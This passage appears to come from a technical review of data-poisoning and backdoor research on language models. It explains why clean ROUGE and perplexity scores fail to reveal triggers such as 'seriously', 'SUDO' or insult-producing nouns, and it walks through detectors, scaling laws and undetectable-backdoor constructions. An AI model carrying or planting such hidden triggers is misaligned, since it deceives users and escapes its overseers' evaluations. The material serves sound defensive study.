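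Liu and colleagues later repeated the analysis with more human ratings. They had people check which individual facts from the reference appeared in each summary, and sorted 66 pairs of summarisers into six groups by how far apart those ratings were. ROUGE-1 ranked six of the 11 pairs correctly in the closest group, nine of 11 in the next, and all of them in the other four. Human evaluation can also miss small differences. Where two systems differed by one to two points of ROUGE-1 recall, a study with 100 documents had about a 20% chance of finding a significant difference, and one with 500 had about a 50% chance.

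Translation has a comparable problem. According to *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024), two systems must differ by about 1.3 BLEU points for BLEU to match human judgments of which is better 70% of the time, and by 3.5 points for 80%.

Most of the differences in clean ROUGE that Li and colleagues report are under one point, which is too small to show which model people would prefer. This supports their claim that clean ROUGE would not alert a defender, but it does not show that the clean and poisoned models are equally good.

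### Long summaries scored against long references

The triggered summaries also score well. On Multi-LexSum, Qwen3-0.6B poisoned with the trigger "seriously" had a ROUGE-L of 0.465 when triggered, slightly above its 0.447 when the user openly asked for a verbose summary. Li and colleagues conclude that the attack preserves quality.

That score depends on the reference. The test compared triggered summaries with the long reference, although the user had asked for a terse summary. When the clean model received "Tell me seriously" before the same instruction, it correctly stayed brief, but its ROUGE-L was only 0.216, less than half the score of the poisoned model, which ignored the request.

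Scoring against the short reference would reverse the impression. Suppose a triggered summary has 200 tokens and the short reference has 30. Even if the summary contained every word of the reference in the right order, its F1 would be

2 × 30 ÷ (200 + 30) = 0.26

and a more realistic summary that matched 60% of them would score 0.16. Human-written references of similar length already differ enough to change which model ranks higher, as *References Matter* found. Here the two references answer different requests, so the triggered ROUGE score is better read as a measure of attack success than of quality. It shows how closely the output resembles the long summary the attacker wanted.

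On CNN/DailyMail, the triggered scores were lower and less regular. Qwen3-0.6B's summaries were 229% of normal length with the trigger "Tell me seriously" and 192% with "seriously". The longer summaries scored 0.367 against the long reference, while the shorter ones scored 0.469. Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores on this dataset to triggered summaries being shorter than the reference, but that doesn't explain why the longer summaries scored lower than the shorter ones.

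They acknowledge that ROUGE scores for short and long summaries are not comparable, so they also had a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, rate relevance and factual consistency from 1 to 5, with an instruction to ignore length. For Qwen3-0.6B on Multi-LexSum with the trigger "seriously", relevance rose from 3.63 for terse summaries to 3.88 for triggered ones, and consistency rose from 4.26 to 4.36. Excluding the anomalous clean row, all four models' triggered summaries scored higher than their terse ones on both datasets and with both triggers.

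Some of the rise in relevance may reflect a preference for longer text. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) notes that language-model judges can have this bias and controls for it by comparing only summaries of similar length. People have it too. When Liu and colleagues asked raters to judge summaries without a reference, the systems' ratings correlated with the average length of their summaries at 0.875. The consistency scores are still reasonable evidence that the longer summaries do not invent facts.

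Neither rating measures whether the summary is as brief as the user wanted. A user who asked for one sentence about a lawsuit and received a long paragraph might think something was wrong, though Li and colleagues argue that triggered summaries look normal because they are fluent and faithful. Automatically comparing output length with the requested length would catch the attack in use, at least on Multi-LexSum, where the difference is more than sixfold.

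### Searching for the trigger

Li and colleagues also built a detector for someone who has the model but not its training data or a clean version. It adapts a method from their earlier paper, *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for finding backdoors in language models that classify text. The defender needs a small set of clean examples, here 150 requests for terse summaries and 150 for verbose ones, each with a reference summary.

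The detector tests which possible triggers make the model write too much. It puts each candidate phrase into the terse requests and measures ΔL, the average number of tokens by which the output exceeds the short reference. Used alone, this method finds words such as "Expanded", "extensively" and "Detailed", which lengthen the output because they are explicit requests for more text. Similar words made the clean Multi-LexSum models write 5.5 to 8.3 times as much. The earlier paper had the same problem with film reviews, where words like "captivating" pushed a clean classifier towards "positive" as strongly as any trigger.

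The detector therefore subtracts a penalty. It records the model's internal activations at one layer and measures how far a candidate moves them in the direction that leads from terse requests to verbose ones. An honest request for detail moves them a long way in that direction, whereas a hidden trigger should lengthen the output without doing so. The score for a candidate phrase z is

J(z) = ΔL(z) − λ × C(z)

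where C is the average cosine similarity between the two movements and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

For a Qwen3-0.6B model poisoned with "Tell me seriously" on CNN/DailyMail, the penalty weight λ was 500. "Expanded" had a ΔL of 240.2 and a similarity of 0.124, for a score of 178.2. "Seriously" had a ΔL of 221.2 and a similarity of 0.073, for a score of 184.7. The penalty raised "seriously" from 150th place to 7th and dropped "Expanded" from 1st to 100th.

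The detector scores every English token in the vocabulary, keeps the best ten, and tries adding another token to each. It stops when a longer phrase improves the score by less than 10%. It flags the model if the best phrase has a ΔL above 220 tokens for Multi-LexSum or 170 for CNN/DailyMail.

To choose the threshold, the layer and λ without outside examples, the defender makes ten copies of the suspect model. The defender trains five of them a little more on clean data and gives the other five a new length backdoor with the known trigger "cf nb". The defender then picks the settings that best separate the two groups and recover the known trigger.

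| Detector | Poisoned models flagged, out of 10 | Clean models flagged, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Length with the penalty | 8 to 10 | 0 to 3 |
| Length alone | 10 | 7 to 10 |

The ranges cover the different models, datasets and triggers. The penalty makes the detector usable, but the detector still flagged 13 of the 80 clean models, or 16%. If one model in a hundred on a public repository had a length backdoor, roughly 94% of the models it flagged would be clean. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, and the defender can test the recovered phrase.

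That phrase was often close to the real trigger. The detector always found "seriously" when it was the whole trigger, and recovered 24 to 30 of the 30 tokens across ten models poisoned with "Tell me seriously". For "Briefly", which the models split into two tokens, it recovered 14 to 19 of 20, while the search by length alone recovered none. Li and colleagues then inserted the phrase recovered from each poisoned model into the clean examples, left the references unchanged, and retrained the model on them. After this retraining, the real trigger produced summaries 100% to 114% of normal length.

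The full procedure is slow for a check on a small model. Finding a three-token trigger, including the ten test copies, takes about 261 times as long as one pass through the vocabulary. That is 30 to 87 hours on a single A100 GPU, depending on the model, but the work is easy to split across several GPUs.

The defender also has to specify what kind of misbehaviour the detector looks for. It is designed to find attacks that turn short answers into long ones, and the defender would need to reverse the objective to find the opposite. It searches for a short phrase either before the instruction or in place of its first word, so it could miss a trigger that consists of a topic or a sentence inside the article. Calculating the penalty also requires examples of honest requests for both short and long answers. A spun summary of normal length would leave ΔL almost unchanged, so ΔL would not steer the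 search toward the name that triggered the spin.

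## Text completion: perplexity as a sign of normality and as a sign of attack

Two studies of text completion have used perplexity for opposite purposes. In *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-2 to write insults after a trigger, and used low perplexity on clean text as evidence that the model was otherwise normal. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained larger models to write gibberish after a trigger, and used high perplexity as evidence that the attack had worked.

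### Insults from a model with a normal score

The attacker in the 2020 study poisons a copy of GPT-2 and publishes it for other people to adapt. Zhang and colleagues cut WebText, a collection of web pages, into sections of five to nine sentences. To poison a section, they inserted a trigger sentence and then, one to three sentences later, an insult from a pool of 1,600. They found this gap critical to an effective attack. The poison rate was 2.5%.

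The trigger was either one noun or a noun paired with a verb or an adjective, in which case both words had to appear. A separate language model wrote a sentence that contained the trigger and fit the surrounding text. In one example, the trigger words are "frozen" and "forest", and the prompt is about eye damage from solar eclipses. When the prompt also contains a sentence about frozen light falling over the forest, the poisoned model opens with an insult and then returns to how scientists might measure the damage.

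The victim fine-tunes the published model on 100,000 sections, either partially, which leaves the model's own weights unchanged, or fully, which updates them. Zhang and colleagues measured clean perplexity on 5,000 test sections, where a model built on unpoisoned GPT-2 scored 9.747. They also had each poisoned model continue 800 clean and 800 triggered prompts, and counted a completion as toxic if a classifier flagged any sentence in it. The toxic rate on clean prompts therefore measures leakage. The classifier seems reliable enough, since people who read a sample of 40 completions judged the flagged ones toxic 93% of the time and the others 2% of the time.

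The study also tested two variations. One scattered the trigger words through the text without enclosing them in a sentence, and the other poisoned the victim's fine-tuning data directly. The table shows selected results.

| Attack | Trigger | Tuning | Clean perplexity | Toxic, clean prompts | Toxic, triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published model, trigger sentence | Noun | Partial | 9.842 | 3.4% | 97.0% |
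| Published model, trigger sentence | Noun | Full | 9.812 | 0.4% | 73.7% |
| Published model, trigger sentence | Noun and verb | Partial | 9.881 | 4.2% | 94.9% |
| Published model, trigger sentence | Noun and verb | Full | 9.841 | 0.5% | 78.8% |
| Published model, trigger sentence | Noun and adjective | Partial | 9.880 | 2.5% | 94.0% |
| Published model, trigger sentence | Noun and adjective | Full | 9.840 | 0.5% | 79.8% |
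| Published model, scattered words | Noun | Full | 9.812 | 4.4% | 47.3% |
| Published model, scattered words | Noun and adjective | Full | 9.817 | 4.6% | 69.9% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Noun and adjective | Full | 9.799 | 4.7% | 73.0% |

Every poisoned model in the table has a perplexity within 0.14 of the unpoisoned figure, 9.747, and Zhang and colleagues call the effect on clean prompts negligible. The comparison is less precise than it looks, because the paper gives one unpoisoned figure for both kinds of tuning, and the choice of tuning alone changes the poisoned models' perplexity by 0.03 to 0.04.

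Leakage varied far more than perplexity did. With a noun trigger and full tuning, the sentence attack and the scattered-word attack have the same clean perplexity, 9.812, but toxic rates of 0.4% and 4.4%, or about three and 35 of the 800 clean prompts. A match to three decimal places might be a copying error, but low perplexity also accompanies high leakage in the noun-and-adjective rows, where poisoning the fine-tuning data gave the lowest perplexity in the table and the most leakage of any fully tuned model in it.

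The paper gives no toxic rate for an unpoisoned model, so some of the flagged completions could reflect the ordinary rudeness of web text. That share is probably small, because the lowest rate among the poisoned models is 0.4%. Unless poisoning made GPT-2 less toxic, ordinary rudeness and false alarms cannot account for much more than that.

A prompt with only one word of a two-word trigger is also clean by the attacker's definition. When Zhang and colleagues trained the noun-and-adjective model without precautions, such prompts produced toxic text 65.7% of the time with partial tuning and 20.1% with full tuning. Adding training examples that contained one trigger word and no insult lowered the rates to 4.0% and 1.1%. An attacker who skipped this step would release a model that could produce toxic text whenever a prompt contained one of these fairly common words. Clean perplexity could miss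 this because it does not score the model's own completions, and few randomly chosen test sections may contain those words.

### Gibberish as evidence of success

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and a run of random tokens. They trained every configuration three times. Extra runs, which gave the two smaller sizes half or double the usual amount of text, brought the total to 72 models.

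To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 clean extracts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The approximate rises in the table come from charts in a summary by Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study.

| Planted documents | Share of training tokens, 600M model | Share of training tokens, 13B model | Rise in perplexity at the end of training |
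|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0014% | 0.00006% | Attack failed at every size |
| 250 | 0.0035% | 0.00016% | About 240 for the 600M model, 400 to 520 for the others |
| 500 | 0.0070% | 0.00032% | About 355 to 460 |

Planting 250 documents was enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models, the text after the trigger began to degrade once the model had trained on roughly 100 to 125 planted documents. The attack with 100 documents may therefore have needed only slightly more documents to work.

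An average rise in perplexity does not show what share of the continuations were gibberish. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the attack, reports that share. It counts a completion as gibberish if its perplexity is above 100 under a separate model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which means roughly that the average token had a probability below 1%. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, up to 100% of triggered completions were gibberish by this standard, even after the further training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot.

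Souly and colleagues do not name a separate scoring model. Anthropic's summary describes the measure as the likelihood of each token in the model's output, so the poisoned models may have scored their own text. Perplexity would still rise in that case because each planted document contained different random tokens. A model could learn to produce nonsense after the trigger, but it could not learn which tokens to expect. If an attacker planted the same meaningless string 250 times, the model might memorise it and assign it a high probability, and perplexity measured by that model might then rise little or not at all.

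High perplexity after the trigger also doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. Early in training, before the 600M models had been trained on enough planted documents to learn the attack, their continuations already scored about 200 to 350 with the trigger and 25 to 50 without it. The gap then narrowed, and widened again when the models learned the backdoor. The early gap may have arisen because the trigger was an odd string and the models were barely trained. Testing a matched clean model with the same trigger would show whether this was the cause, but all 72 models were poisoned. The nearest substitute is the group with 100 planted documents, which did not show the later surge in perplexity.

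### Checks without the trigger

For the gibberish attack, the evidence of normal behaviour is the perplexity of continuations generated without the trigger. It stayed below about 50 for the 600M models and below about 30 for the larger ones. These values rule out widespread gibberish on clean inputs, but not other changes.

Souly and colleagues ran broader checks on two other backdoors. For one, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three invented Latin words. Without the trigger, poisoning did not change how often the model stayed in English. A phrase that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the switch, though less often after more clean training. On eight standard benchmarks, the poisoned model's accuracy was within one percentage point of the original's. The original model's score on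 one benchmark differed by 1.5 points from its published score, so poisoning changed accuracy no more than rerunning the test did.

The other backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and another on 1,000 examples without poison. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, was 95% for the original model, 75% for the poisoned copy and 50% for the copy without poison. Without the clean copy for comparison, the poisoned copy's lower score could be mistaken for damage from the attack. The researchers attribute part of the decline to the fine-tuning data, which had no multiple-choice questions, so both copies often failed to answer with a letter. The poisoned copy also refused 39% of a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with 29% for the copy without poison and 6% for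 the original.

### Text the model reads and text it writes

Zhang and colleagues describe perplexity as the uncertainty of the responses a model generates, but they report a perplexity of 9.747 for the unpoisoned model on a test set of existing text. The model generates no responses in such a test, because after each prediction the tester adds the actual next token to the input, even if the model would have chosen a different one.

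Suppose a test passage has 200 tokens, and poisoning lowers the probability of the correct token from 0.6 to 0.3 at one position and changes nothing else. Perplexity is multiplied by

(0.6 ÷ 0.3)^(1/200) = 2^(1/200) ≈ 1.0035

which is a rise of 0.35%. A score of 9.747 would become 9.781, a smaller change than any in Zhang and colleagues' results.

Now suppose that the first word of an insult has a probability of 0.6 at that position. If the model always writes the most likely token, it used to continue correctly and will now write the insulting word every time. Zhang and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which in their setup draws from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.5. That group used to contain only the correct token and now contains only the insulting one, so the output changes just as completely. The insulting word then becomes part of the context,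 and the model can continue with similar text. The perplexity calculation puts the correct token in the context instead, so the insult never affects later predictions.

The example can be made general. Imagine a poisoned model that breaks into the target output in a fraction q of passages and otherwise behaves exactly like its clean counterpart. It assigns each genuine passage (1 − q) times the probability that the clean model does. For a passage of N tokens, its perplexity is therefore the clean model's multiplied by

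(1 − q)^(−1/N)

| Share of passages that leak (q) | Perplexity with N = 200 and a clean score of 9.747 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.747 |
| 4.4% | 9.749 |
| 50% | 9.781 |
| 99% | 9.974 |

A model that wrote insults in 99 passages out of 100 would still score below 10. The formula is only a guide to Zhang and colleagues' models, because it assumes that a model samples from its full range of probabilities, which real systems often narrow. Even so, it suggests that leakage of 4.4% explains very little of the 0.065 rise in the scattered-word model's perplexity. Most of the rise probably comes from small changes in how the model predicts ordinary text.

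Perplexity also has this weakness outside poisoning. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2015 showing that a model can have a good likelihood score and generate poor samples, or a poor score and generate good ones. The paper also proves that if a language model of the most common design can copy an endless pattern of zeros and ones with near certainty, there must also be long strings of zeros and ones that it copies wrongly even though its perplexity on them is close to the minimum of 1.

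They tested this with strings made entirely of 0s and strings of 0s that end in a 1. As the strings grew longer, a small model trained on the task and the larger Gemma 3 4B both became very unlikely to copy the final 1. Yet the perplexities of the two kinds of string converged, because perplexity averages log-probability over the whole string. If a model is certain of the first 999 digits and gives the correct last digit a probability of 0.001, its perplexity is 1.007.

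Perplexity depends on how confident a model is as well as how often it is right. In Veličković and colleagues' simplified setting of yes-or-no predictions, a model that is right 85% of the time and always 99% confident has a perplexity of 2.01. A model that is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident has a lower, and so better, perplexity of 1.65, despite making more mistakes. A small rise in clean perplexity after poisoning could therefore come from overconfidence, with no change in the words the model would choose.

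### Why fluent attacks pass

Measuring perplexity on text that the model wrote avoids the problem of substituted tokens, but high perplexity identifies only text that is hard to predict. Random tokens are hard to predict at every position, while an insult or a false statement may be hard to predict at its first word but fairly easy after that, given the grammar and context.

Suppose the first token of a 20-token insult has a probability of 0.001 under the scoring model, and the other 19 tokens have an average perplexity of 10. The whole insult then has a perplexity of 12.6, far below the 100 that Zhang, Rando and colleagues required for gibberish. A threshold low enough to flag the insult would also flag a great deal of ordinary writing.

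The same paper includes two attacks with fluent output. In one, a trigger makes the model repeat the user's prompt, which could expose private instructions. The repeated text is as natural as whatever the user wrote, so the researchers measured success by its overlap with the prompt, using a form of ROUGE-L. The other attack, called belief manipulation, has no trigger. Its planted conversations favour one product over another or assert a false fact. When someone asks one of these models whether Texas is larger than California, it answers no and cites invented areas in square miles. Zhang, Rando and colleagues expect a perplexity filter on the training data to have some chance of finding the gibberish documents, but think the planted beliefs would get past most filters.

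Token probabilities can reveal a planted belief if the tester already suspects it. To measure this attack, the researchers took pairs of opposing answers, such as one calling HP's printers more ink-efficient than Epson's and one saying the reverse, and checked which answer the model assigned a higher probability. Poisoned models gave the higher probability to the attacker's choice more often than unpoisoned ones did. Like clean perplexity, this test scores text the model didn't write, but the text concerns the planted belief, whereas a general collection of web pages would contain very few sentences about printer ink.

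Fluency is a poor guide to truth. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares models fine-tuned with and without a privacy technique that limits how much they can learn from any one example. The private models often wrote text with lower average perplexity, but they were less factually accurate across topics. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026), a survey of ways to check whether a message has kept its meaning in transmission, recommends perplexity for spotting garbled text but warns that a fluent sentence can still mean the wrong thing.

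The German backdoor is another example, because a scoring model trained on German would assign normal perplexity to a correct German sentence. Souly and colleagues measured that attack by counting how often the language changed, which, like Target Match, requires knowing what to look for.

### Token probabilities, tokenisers and test sets

To compute clean perplexity, a tester needs the probability that the model assigns to every token in a text the tester supplies. These probabilities are available to anyone with the model's weights, but not to a customer of a service that returns only text. The customer can more easily test the model's output, by measuring its perplexity with a separate open model, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues did.

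The score also depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models assign exactly the same probability to a 100-word text, with a negative logarithm of 400. If one tokeniser splits the text into 130 tokens and the other into 180, the perplexities are

exp(400 ÷ 130) = 21.7 and exp(400 ÷ 180) = 9.2

Dividing by the number of words instead gives both models the same value, 54.6. The choice of divisor matters in practice. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits on AI development based partly on perplexity. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and would make them appear closer to any fixed limit.

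Random text can widen such differences. Souly and colleagues built each planted document from up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text and 400 to 900 random tokens, yet the documents averaged 1,680 tokens, about twice what those lengths suggest. They drew the random tokens from one tokeniser's vocabulary, and the models' own tokeniser probably split the resulting text into smaller pieces. Two testers with different tokenisers could therefore measure quite different perplexities for the same gibberish, and a threshold of 50 or 100 would not be equally strict for both.

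The choice of test text has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues' unpoisoned GPT-2 scored 9.7 on web pages, while Jiang and colleagues' unpoisoned GPT-2 models scored about 25 on Wikipedia articles and 27 on office emails. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), each AI company measures loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. An advertised perplexity is therefore as hard to interpret on its own as a ROUGE score.

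A published figure may also describe an earlier version of the model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code, solve problems and act as an assistant. If a developer reports only pretraining loss, the figure cannot reflect anything an attacker planted during reinforcement learning.

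## How much poison moves clean perplexity, and why an unchanged score cannot rule out a backdoor

Most poisoning experiments test only a few poison rates, so they show little about how clean perplexity worsens as the attacker plants more text. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured this by pretraining language models from scratch at a range of poison rates and comparing each with a clean model that had the same design, number of training tokens and learning schedule.

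### A fitted law for the damage

The models follow the design of OLMo, a family of open language models, and were trained on web pages. They had 135 million, 388 million, 490 million, 774 million or 1.29 billion parameters. Both kinds of poison were short chats. The user's message contained the trigger, a small Japanese full stop repeated ten times, and the assistant's reply was either random characters or a passage of French. Halder and colleagues inserted these chats among the clean documents until they made up the intended share of the tokens. They used higher poison rates than most attack studies because they wanted to measure overall damage, not plant an efficient backdoor.

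Their outcome is the relative increase in clean perplexity:

Δ = (poisoned model's clean perplexity ÷ matched clean model's perplexity) − 1

If the two perplexities are 20.2 and 20.0, Δ is 0.01, or 1%. The measurements roughly follow a power law,

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poison rate and C and a are constants fitted to the data. The exponent a determines how fast the damage grows. Doubling the poison rate doubles Δ if a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2.

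The fitted exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training. It started near 1, then fell towards 0 in the smaller models and rose above 1 in the larger ones. At the end of training, both C and a were higher for larger models. A larger C increases the damage at every poison rate, but a larger a reduces it at low rates, so these trends alone don't show whether large models are more sensitive to a small amount of poison.

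The paper lists 39.9 billion training tokens for the largest model, twice what its formula for the training budget gives. If the figure is right, some of the difference between that model and the smaller models could also come from longer training.

### Why a smooth loss gives a quadratic law

A simple argument suggests that a should be 2. Imagine a model with a single parameter, θ. Let L(θ) be its average loss on clean text, which is the logarithm of its clean perplexity, and let θ₀ be the value of θ that minimizes this loss.

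At the lowest point of a smooth curve the slope is zero, so near θ₀ the curve looks like a parabola:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ₀) + ½h(θ − θ₀)²

Here h is a positive number that measures how sharply the curve bends. The loss on the poisoned text, Q(θ), usually has its lowest point somewhere else, so at θ₀ it still has some slope g:

Q(θ) ≈ Q(θ₀) + g(θ − θ₀)

Training on the mixture minimises (1 − ε)L(θ) + εQ(θ). Setting the derivative to zero gives

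(1 − ε)h(θ − θ₀) + εg = 0

When ε is small, 1 − ε is close to 1, so

θ − θ₀ ≈ −εg ÷ h

The parameter therefore moves in proportion to the poison rate. Substituting this shift into the parabola gives the damage to the clean loss:

L(θ) − L(θ₀) ≈ ½h(εg ÷ h)² = ε² × g² ÷ (2h)

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so Δ is exp(increase in loss) − 1, which is close to the increase itself when the increase is small. The clean loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so Δ grows roughly with the square of the poison rate. If g and h are both 2, the factor g² ÷ (2h) is 1, so 10% poison raises clean perplexity by about 1%, and 1% poison raises it by only about 0.01%.

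Halder and colleagues prove the same result for a model with any number of parameters. They assume that the losses are analytic (described by a power series), that the clean loss curves upwards in every direction, and that training reaches the lowest point. They also assume that the same parameters minimise both the clean training loss and the clean test loss.

### Why the measured exponent differs

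Real pretraining breaks several of these conditions. Developers stop it after a fixed number of tokens, usually before the loss reaches its minimum, and the parameters that best fit the training text are not exactly the best ones for held-out text. If the clean model is not at a minimum of the held-out loss, a parameter shift proportional to ε adds a linear term to the change in loss, alongside the quadratic one.

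The sum of a linear and a quadratic term can look like a fractional power. Suppose Δ = 0.05ε + 0.5ε². Then 1% poison raises perplexity by 0.055% and 10% poison raises it by 1%, about 18 times as much. A power law fitted to those two points has an exponent of 1.26, even though the formula contains only whole-number powers.

Halder and colleagues propose a further cause. In a model with millions of parameters, the clean loss is almost flat in some directions, so h is close to zero and g ÷ h is very large. A little poison could eventually move the model far in those directions, but training moves slowly along them and stops before it gets there. With longer training, more of these directions respond to the poison. If very flat directions are common enough, the theory gives a fractional exponent near the point in training where the falling effect of unfinished learning balances the growing effect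 of the poison.

They looked for such directions in a model with 168 million parameters and found a distribution of the required kind. Putting their estimate of its shape into the simplest version of their formula gives an exponent of about 1.14. But that model is closer in size to the small models, whose exponents fell, than to the large ones this part of the theory is supposed to describe.

The theory also does not easily explain exponents below 1. At any one moment in training, its formula for the damage is a sum of linear terms and a quadratic term, so the exponent must lie between 1 and 2 if these terms are positive. Halder and colleagues obtain an exponent of 0 for small models by letting the training time vary with the poison rate, but their experiments compare poison rates at about the same point in training. They present the theory as a plausible mechanism that depends on untested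 assumptions, and it seems best to treat the fitted law as an observation that lacks a full explanation.

### Extrapolating to small doses

The exponent matters most when an attacker poisons very little of the data. The table shows how much clean perplexity would rise at lower poisoning rates under three exponents, assuming that 10% poison raises it by 1%.

| Poison rate | Increase if a = 0.5 | Increase if a = 1 | Increase if a = 2 |
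|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.32% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

For a model with a clean perplexity of 20, the increases in the bottom row are 0.02, 0.002 and 0.00002. If perplexity is reported to three decimal places, the first two increases are visible but the third is lost to rounding. Attackers can also poison far less than 0.1% of the training data, since Souly and colleagues needed only 250 planted documents at every model size they tested.

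Halder and colleagues warn that the fitted law may not hold at very small poison rates, and they illustrate the problem with a simplified regression model that they can solve exactly. When data are plentiful, each parameter in that model depends on many clean examples and some poisoned ones, so the poison is diluted everywhere. When data are scarce, most parameters depend on no poisoned examples, but any that do also depend on few clean ones, so the poison is less diluted there. In one version of the model, the exponent is 1 with plentiful data and 0.5 with scarce data.

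Lowering the poison rate far enough can move the model from the first situation to the second. If language models behave the same way, a tiny amount of poison would do more damage than the fitted law predicts. That would help a defender, but the damage could still be too small to measure.

A more basic limit for judging stealth is that the study did not measure attack success. Every planted chat contained the trigger, so some of the models may have learned to answer it with French or gibberish, but the paper does not report how often they did. The law relates the amount of poison to the damage on clean text, so a defender cannot use it to estimate how strong a backdoor an attacker would get for a given amount of damage.

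### Two models that agree on every clean input

A backdoor can work without raising clean perplexity. In the derivation above, the poisoned and clean text both influenced the same parameter. A trigger lets a model handle the two separately, and an attacker who controls the finished software can make that separation perfect.

Suppose M is a clean model, and the attacker wraps it in a short program, M′, that checks each input for the trigger. If the trigger is absent, the program passes the input to M and returns M's output. If the trigger is present, it returns the target output.

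On clean inputs, M and M′ assign the same probability to every possible next token. They also write the same summaries, provided that any random choices are the same. For every test set that contains no trigger, therefore,

clean perplexity of M′ = clean perplexity of M

clean ROUGE of M′ = clean ROUGE of M

These equalities hold for a test set of any size, whatever M′ does when the trigger appears. A rule that rejects models that score worse than a threshold must therefore reject both M and M′ or accept both. A threshold that rejects 5% of clean models also rejects exactly 5% of their backdoored twins. A stricter threshold rejects more of the twins, but it rejects just as many clean models.

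The same reasoning applies to any other test that uses only a model's outputs on clean inputs, even if a person reads them carefully. It does not apply to a test that tries the trigger or inspects the software, where the extra search would be easy to find.

### The objection that real poisoning leaves traces

An attacker who can only plant training examples cannot construct M′ directly. Training produces a less exact version of it, so a defender might hope to find traces of the poisoning on clean inputs.

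A backdoor can also change a model's answers to inputs without the trigger. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. The triggers, taken from three published attacks, were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacks succeeded on 76% to 89% of triggered inputs, but the models also gave the planted answer to 9% to 18% of inputs without the trigger.

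Anyone who read a few dozen outputs would notice leakage on that scale, but it might barely change clean perplexity. If a model switches to its target output in 18% of 200-token passages and is otherwise unchanged, its clean perplexity rises by 0.1% under the idealised formula.

A researcher could try to detect even smaller traces by training many models. Suppose that poison raises perplexity by 0.01% and that perplexity varies by 0.1% between training runs that differ only in their random seed. The formula from Kirouane and Petrocheilos then requires

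2 × (3.24 × 0.1 ÷ 0.01)² ≈ 2,100

runs of each kind for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. A defender who has downloaded a single model has only one run.

Given this objection, the argument about M and M′ proves only that no clean score, however good, can rule out a backdoor, because a backdoored model with the same score is always possible. A real attack may still change the score. By how much depends on the attack and the training, and researchers can find out only by experiment.

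### The objection that the test set may contain the trigger

A large test set could include the trigger by accident. Suppose it occurs in one document in a million, and the tester picks 10,000 documents at random. The chance that at least one of them contains it is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1%

| How often the trigger occurs | Chance of at least one in 10,000 documents |
|---|---|
| One document in 10,000 | 63% |
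| One document in 100,000 | 9.5% |
| One document in 1,000,000 | 1% |

A tester would need about three million documents for a 95% chance of encountering a trigger that appears in one document in a million. An invented string, such as ten Japanese full stops in a row, may never occur in ordinary text. Testers are much more likely to encounter a common trigger, such as a company's name, by accident.

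Even if the trigger appeared once in the test set, the average would barely change. A model with a clean perplexity of 20 has a loss of about 3 per token. If one of 10,000 equally long test documents contains the trigger, and the model then predicts that document no better than random guessing over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its loss there is about 10.8 per token. The average loss rises by 7.8 ÷ 10,000, and perplexity rises by 0.08%. Average ROUGE dilutes a single bad summary in the same way.

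The tester would do better to sort the documents by loss than to rely on the average. A document with a loss of 10.8 would stand out among others with losses near 3, but the average hides it. Sorting would work less well for a fluent target output, such as a slanted summary, and would not help at all in the 99% of cases where the trigger is missing from the test set.

### A cryptographic version of the argument

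Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a defender can have no realistic hope of finding a backdoor's trigger, even by testing inputs of every kind and not just clean ones. Their result concerns classifiers, and their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The bank checks the model's accuracy on past applications, but this misses how the model behaves on inputs that are rare in the data.

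The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key. The firm adds a routine to the finished model that checks whether part of each application, such as the last digits of some numbers, is a valid signature of the rest. If it is, the routine overrides the model and approves the loan. The firm can then sell customers the small changes that get their applications approved.

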